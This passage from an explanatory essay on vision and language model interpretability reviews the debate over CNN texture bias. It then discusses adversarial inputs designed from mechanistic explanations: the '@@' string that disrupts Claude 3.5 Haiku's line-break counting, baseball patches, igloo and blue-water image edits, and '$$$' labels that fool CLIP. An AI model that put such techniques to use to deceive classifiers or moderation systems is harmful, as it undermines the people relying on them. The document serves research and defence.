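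Hermann and colleagues also trained probes on the networks' activations for cue-conflict images. A probe on AlexNet's convolutional layers could identify the shape 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time, although AlexNet's own answers matched the texture more often than the shape. Someone with only the probe results would have wrongly predicted that AlexNet favoured shape. The shape information was present in the convolutional layers but became harder to decode in the layers that produce the answer.

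Their figures also show a weakness in shape bias as a measure. One ResNet-50 learned its features by predicting how far each image had been rotated, and another learned them from ordinary category labels.

| How ResNet-50 learned its features | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |

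The rotation network has a much higher shape bias, but its answers match the shape hardly more often. Nearly all of the difference in bias comes from its poorer recognition of textures. In contrast, the changes to the training images that produced a shape bias of 62.2% did increase the use of shape, since the share of answers matching the shape rose from 11.7% to 38.3%.

### Removing one cue at a time

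Researchers soon treated the preference for texture as established. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022) called it "well-documented" and tested some of the many algorithms others had proposed to reduce it. Some of those tested had no significant effect.

Burgert and colleagues object to the cue-conflict test itself. They argue that the cue a network follows in a conflict may be the more prominent one, not necessarily the one it depends on in ordinary photographs. They also identify three faults in the test's design.

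- The texture images contain colour and local shape as well as texture. For man-made objects, which make up 11 of the 16 categories, the texture was typically a picture of many copies of the object. A network that answers "bottle" may be recognising the shapes of small bottles.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object, so the image contains more evidence for the texture category.
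- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the objects' silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Their alternative is feature suppression. They removed one kind of information from a photograph and measured how much accuracy fell, which resembles an ablation applied to the image instead of the network. To remove global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To remove local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while mostly preserving edges, and colour by converting the image to greyscale. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs from 16 categories, and this time people chose from written category names.

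The table gives accuracy after suppression as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| Observer | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
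| CLIP (a transformer trained on captioned images) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Removing local shape hurt the performance of every network, and of the human participants, more than removing texture or colour did. When Burgert and colleagues removed two kinds of information at once, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that better training can greatly reduce their reliance on local shape.

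### What the new figures contradict

These results conflict with the 2018 claim less than the two titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the training data, not to CNNs themselves, so evidence that it is not inherent does not contradict them. Their texture hypothesis also compared texture with *global* shape. In seven of the eight CNNs that Burgert and colleagues tested (all but EfficientNet), reducing texture did more damage than removing global shape. People showed the opposite pattern, though the difference was small.

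The new finding is that local shape matters, a possibility that the earlier choice between shape and texture left out. It counts against an extreme version of the texture account, in which networks use only tiny patches. In an image 224 pixels wide, the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so shuffling them would leave about three-fifths of all patches nine pixels wide intact. A network that used only such patches should have kept more than 27.6% of its accuracy.

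But shuffling also adds block edges to the photographs. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same edges on unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, these lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54.0%, compared with 6.9% for full shuffling. That is about half the drop caused by full shuffling, although the lines also interrupt some contours. Burgert and colleagues conclude that block edges alone can't explain the results and that the main effect comes from disrupting local structure. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, still scored 91.1% with the same lines, so the problem is much smaller for some networks.

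The networks also had to meet a stricter standard than people, because an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. When the researchers accepted the network's top choice instead, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy on images with local shape removed rose from 27.6% to 36.1%, still far below human accuracy.

The biggest difficulty is that the alterations differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' checks of their method, smoothing at nearly the setting used in the experiment left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. These percentages come from different measures, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a network that depended equally on both cues could lose much more accuracy from the shuffle because the shuffle removes more. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce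 each kind of information without eliminating it, and that no method isolates one kind perfectly.

### Two new tests with different answers

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) tries to correct for this difference. It compares shape and texture suppression at levels estimated to reduce the differences between categories equally. Across five ImageNet-trained CNNs, accuracy was then lower when texture was suppressed than when shape was, which reverses the 2025 ranking.

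The result depends on how the researchers suppressed texture. They used Gaussian blur, which also weakens small contours. Burgert and colleagues found that one setting of this blur left only about 66% of the shape information, while the edge-preserving filter left about 80%. Some of the accuracy lost to blurring may therefore come from the loss of local shape, which Burgert and colleagues consider the most important cue.

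Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, question whether cue-conflict images contain two recognisable cues. They asked 88 people to identify the shape in some images and the texture in others. Agreement between people was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

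Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape bias formula. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When they damaged networks by storing their numbers at lower and lower precision, ImageNet accuracy fell but shape bias rose. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) similarly warns against ignoring accuracy, but still uses shape bias as one measure of how closely a network resembles people.

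They also object that limiting a network's answers to a few categories distorts its choices, but their results on this point support the texture account. With the limit, the CNNs they tested correctly identified the shape in an average of 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 30%. Without it, the averages were 4% and 21%. Shape's share of the correct answers was therefore 40% with the limit and 16% without it, so on these averages the limit made the networks look less biased towards texture.

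Their own benchmark shows shape and texture in separate images, and scores a network by how highly it ranks the right category among all its possible answers. ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49 on this benchmark, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. But the shape images come from ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as clocks, and the texture images from ten others with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The balance therefore depends partly on how easy each set of categories is to recognise. The benchmark also measures what a network can recognise from one cue alone, not which cue it follows when both are present.

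### A narrower question than the one asked

The cue-conflict test showed whether networks follow shape or texture when style transfer puts the two in conflict. That result still stands, because Burgert and colleagues criticised the images but did not report a corrected version of the test. Geirhos and colleagues went further and concluded that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". A network's preference between conflicting cues is weak evidence about which cues it needs to classify an ordinary photograph, where shape and texture agree.

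Researchers treated the test as close to decisive from late 2018 until September 2025, although some questioned parts of it before then. The success of the experiment with repainted photographs probably added to their confidence. It confirmed that training can change the preference, but it used the same measure and test images as the first experiment, so it could not reveal a fault in the measure or the images.

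Researchers could test the objections to the images by confining the texture to the object, using only textures without small objects in them, such as fur and skin, and asking people to choose from written names. If the faults produced the original result, the networks' shape bias should rise, to well above 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50, and people's should fall. The networks' weaker texture preference with the cut-out textures of 2018 hints at the first change.

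There is good evidence that ImageNet-trained CNNs prefer texture in cue-conflict images and that this preference depends on how they are trained. It is again an open question whether they rely more on texture or on local shape in ordinary photographs, because the answer has so far changed with the method used to remove each cue.

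## Inputs built to fool a network from a description of its mechanism

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to build an input that fools it in a predictable way. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They then used their explanation to choose a two-character string, `@@`, that disrupts the decision. Tests with 180 strings make it unlikely that any odd string would do the same, which is the obvious rival explanation. But the most disruptive strings mostly resembled computer code, which suggests a narrower rival that the tests can't exclude, namely that code-like strings in general disrupt the decision.

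### Deciding where to break a line

Emails, court rulings and source code often limit lines to a fixed number of characters. A model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too, although it isn't given the lengths of its tokens. In one test prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

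Gurnee and colleagues describe four steps.

1. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last newline. Each head attends to that newline for the first several tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention left on the newline gives a rough count of tokens. The heads in effect multiply this by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens.
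2. At each newline, the model records the width of the line that has just ended, apparently by a similar method with partly different heads.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the two. They attend to an earlier newline when the current count is slightly below the recorded width, and together they estimate how many characters remain.
4. Late in the network, the model combines this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a newline if the word won't fit.

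The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a curve that twists through about six dimensions, and this shape makes the third step possible. If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, a head could only multiply them, and the product would have no distinctive value when the two nearly matched. A boundary head can instead rotate one curve onto the other, so that a count of 45, for example, lines up with a width of 50.

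One boundary head isn't enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output is similar at 5 and at 17. After finding the first head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others.

They also intervened on the count. Removing the main dimensions of the curve greatly affected the model's loss only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average activations for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. These results support the first step well, but it is less clear how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles words made of several tokens.

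### A string that diverts the counting heads

Gurnee and colleagues looked for an input that would disrupt the count by examining what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. Some heads that usually attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to `@@` in git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file. In a diff, `@@` encloses a header of line numbers, so it can make sense to start counting there. If the heads respond to `@@` the same way in ordinary prose, inserting it should make the model misjudge the length of a line.

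Inserting `@@` into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length disrupted the newline prediction and made the heads attend to `@@` as well as to the previous newline.

The diverted heads help to measure lines and are distinct from the boundary heads, which compare the count with the width. Because the diverted attention starts from newline tokens, where the model records widths, the insertion probably distorts the recorded width more than the current line's count. Gurnee and colleagues describe the effect more loosely, as a change in the estimated character count.

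### Ruling out a general disturbance

Strange text often changes a model's output, so a lost line break is weak evidence by itself. In the name task, a sentence about John served as the control for an extra mention of Mary. For the line break, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same positions, and half of the strings were a repeated character.

Without an insertion, the model gives the newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings changed this only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. Strings with a repeated character were not clearly more disruptive than the others. The paper lists seven strings that lowered the probability much more: a pair of backticks, a backtick followed by a comma, `>>`, `}}`, `;|`, `||` and `@@`. The more a string diverted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to change the newline probability,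 especially for pairs used in code.

This is strong evidence that not just any odd string would work. Seven strings out of 180 is about 4%, so a random string would probably have done much less damage than `@@`.

A narrower rival explanation remains possible. Code symbols might lead the model to predict code, where the line width of the earlier prose no longer matters. The counting heads might also attend to these symbols, since such symbols often mark where a stretch of code begins. The disruption and the diverted attention would then occur together without one causing the other.

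Suppose, using invented numbers, that `@@` had a 90% chance of being highly disruptive if the explanation is right, 4% if disruptive strings are scattered at random, and 50% if code symbols in general disrupt the model. Finding that `@@` is highly disruptive would multiply the odds of the explanation by more than 20 relative to the random account, but by only 1.8 relative to the code-symbol account.

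Two further tests could separate the explanations that remain. Researchers could insert `@@` while forcing the counting heads to keep their original attention pattern. They could also try to build an illusion that adds a line break instead of removing one. In the "tin" prompt, the model normally continues the line, because the word and its space need four characters and eight are left. Suppose `@@` takes up the fifth and sixth characters of each earlier 50-character line. Heads that measured only from `@@` would record a width of 44, which leaves two characters after "called", so the model should break the line too early. (The heads actually divide their attention, so the string might have to go further along the line.)

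| Explanation | Strings that disrupt the model | Result if attention is held fixed | Result on the "tin" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any odd string disturbs it | Nearly all | Newline still lost | No reason for an early break |
| Code symbols make it expect code | Code symbols | Newline mostly still lost | No reason for an early break |
| `@@` diverts the counting heads | Those that divert the heads | Newline returns | Early break |

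One existing result favours diverted counting. Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model which of two texts was shorter, with `@@` inserted in one of them. The insertion changed the model's answer, and the change depended on how much text came after `@@`. If that text was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as shorter. The model therefore seems to measure from `@@`, which we would not expect from a general disturbance. But it might simply treat `@@` as the start of the relevant text, which needn't involve the same heads. They also give no success rate for this task.

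Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers would need to run the missing tests on open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) identifies some candidates. When prose was wrapped at 150 characters, Gemma 2 9B predicted 77.9% of the line breaks, while no version of GPT-2 predicted more than 19.7%. A linear probe could read the position in the line from Gemma's activations with an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.985 for Claude. But T-Tech found the position most readable in later layers than Gurnee and colleagues had found in Claude, so the open models may count differently. This evidence comes from probes, so researchers would first have to show that the open models use the position information.

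The dispute over the illusion has narrowed. The comparison strings exclude a disturbance from any odd insertion, but not one from code symbols.

### Patches chosen from maps of an image classifier

Researchers had already built attacks from explanations of image classifiers. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the features detected by InceptionV1, the network called GoogLeNet in the texture experiments. They collected activations from a million ImageNet photographs, averaged similar ones, and generated an image to represent each average.

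One of the images associated with great white sharks seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. Carter and colleagues therefore pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

The researchers then tested ten patches, each on 1,000 photographs of the relevant category. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two out of five photographs, or about half with the best choice of corner and size. The researchers also compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that it didn't work merely by covering part of the original object.

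The noise patch is a weak control for the baseball because it doesn't contain an object. The network might respond to any ball, or it might classify whales as sharks whenever something makes the whale harder to recognise. Pasting in a ball without red stitching would test both possibilities.

Another attack added noodles to a frying pan to make the network classify it as a wok. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs showed more noodles in woks than in frying pans. Anyone who had looked through those photographs could have predicted this attack without examining the network. The baseball attack is better evidence for the map, because it is hard to see why anyone would have tried it without the map.

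### Attacks from descriptions of neurons

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described individual neurons in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they searched for the combination of human labels, such as "water or river, but not blue", that best matched the image regions where it was active. They then altered images to change the activity of neurons that favoured a particular answer.

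One neuron that made the answer "clean room" more likely was also active for ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron made "swimming hole" more likely and was active for water that wasn't blue. Making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".

Mu and Andreas also tried these images on three other networks trained on the same collection of scenes. The blue water fooled many of the networks, but the igloo attack generally did not transfer. The blue-water attack is more useful to an attacker but weaker evidence about the neuron. If networks whose neurons nobody had described make the same mistake, a bias in the training photographs explains it just as well, and Mu and Andreas draw that conclusion themselves. The igloo attack exploits something particular to the network they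 examined, as we would expect of an attack based on a description of one of its neurons.

Even when descriptions used up to ten labels per neuron, their average overlap with the neuron's activity was only 0.099, where 1 is a perfect match. A successful attack therefore shows that a description captures something the neuron responds to, but not that it covers most of what the neuron does.

The same method produced attacks on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron was active when the second sentence contained "nobody", and it favoured the answer "contradiction". Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the network wrongly answer "contradiction". But earlier research had found that "nobody" was among the words most strongly associated with "contradiction" in the training data, so counting words would have suggested the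 same attack.

### Written labels that mislead CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes a "finance neuron" that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers used the string to activate this neuron and made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

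OpenAI attributes such attacks to the model's ability to read, and reports that even handwritten text in a photograph can often fool it. That ability is a rival explanation for their success, because anyone who knew that CLIP could read would expect a dog labelled "piggy bank" to confuse it, even without knowing anything about its neurons.

The "$$$" attack is more specific because the string doesn't name the wrong answer. But a model that had learned to associate dollar signs with money might choose "piggy bank" without using the finance neuron. Disabling that neuron would help distinguish the two explanations. If the neuron is responsible, "$$$" should stop working, while the written words "piggy bank" might still succeed.

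### Attacks found without an explanation

Attackers can fool a network without understanding it, by using an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts an input until the network makes a mistake. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that patches optimised this way are far more effective than the ones they chose by hand.

In *One Thing to Fool them All* (2021), an optimised, printed patch that looked like an owl made a ResNet-50 classify a scene with jeans as a loggerhead turtle, with a probability of 0.93. The researchers also used optimised patches to work out which natural images would fool the network when pasted into a scene. This produced copy-and-paste attacks like those of Mu and Andreas, but in the reverse order: the researchers found a successful attack first and then interpreted it.

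An attack's strength is therefore a poor measure of the explanation used to design it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attacks exploit overlaps between features, which arise because networks represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition). If this is right, an input designed to affect one mechanism might succeed through an overlap with another.

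Other recent work uses mechanisms mainly for defence. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) attacked classifiers of toxic text, then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible for the errors. Zeroing those heads improved accuracy on the attacked text while preserving it on ordinary text. This is evidence that the heads help cause the errors, but the paper found them by studying attacks that already worked, so it doesn't show whether knowing about the heads would have led anyone to those attacks.

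*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) comes closer to using a mechanism to find attacks. It trains language models to resist attacks, and saves computation by focusing the search on the components most relevant to the unwanted behaviour. If this worked, it would be evidence that those components matter, but little evidence of what they compute.

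The 180 strings in the line-break study come closest here to a direct comparison of attacks found with and without an explanation. They amount to a small search without one, and several of them were also highly disruptive. A fairer comparison would give two teams the same number of attempts but tell only one of them the proposed mechanism. Before running the model, both teams would have to predict which wrong answer each attack would produce. If the team that knew the mechanism predicted the error correctly more often, that would be good evidence for the explanation, even if the other team found stronger attacks.
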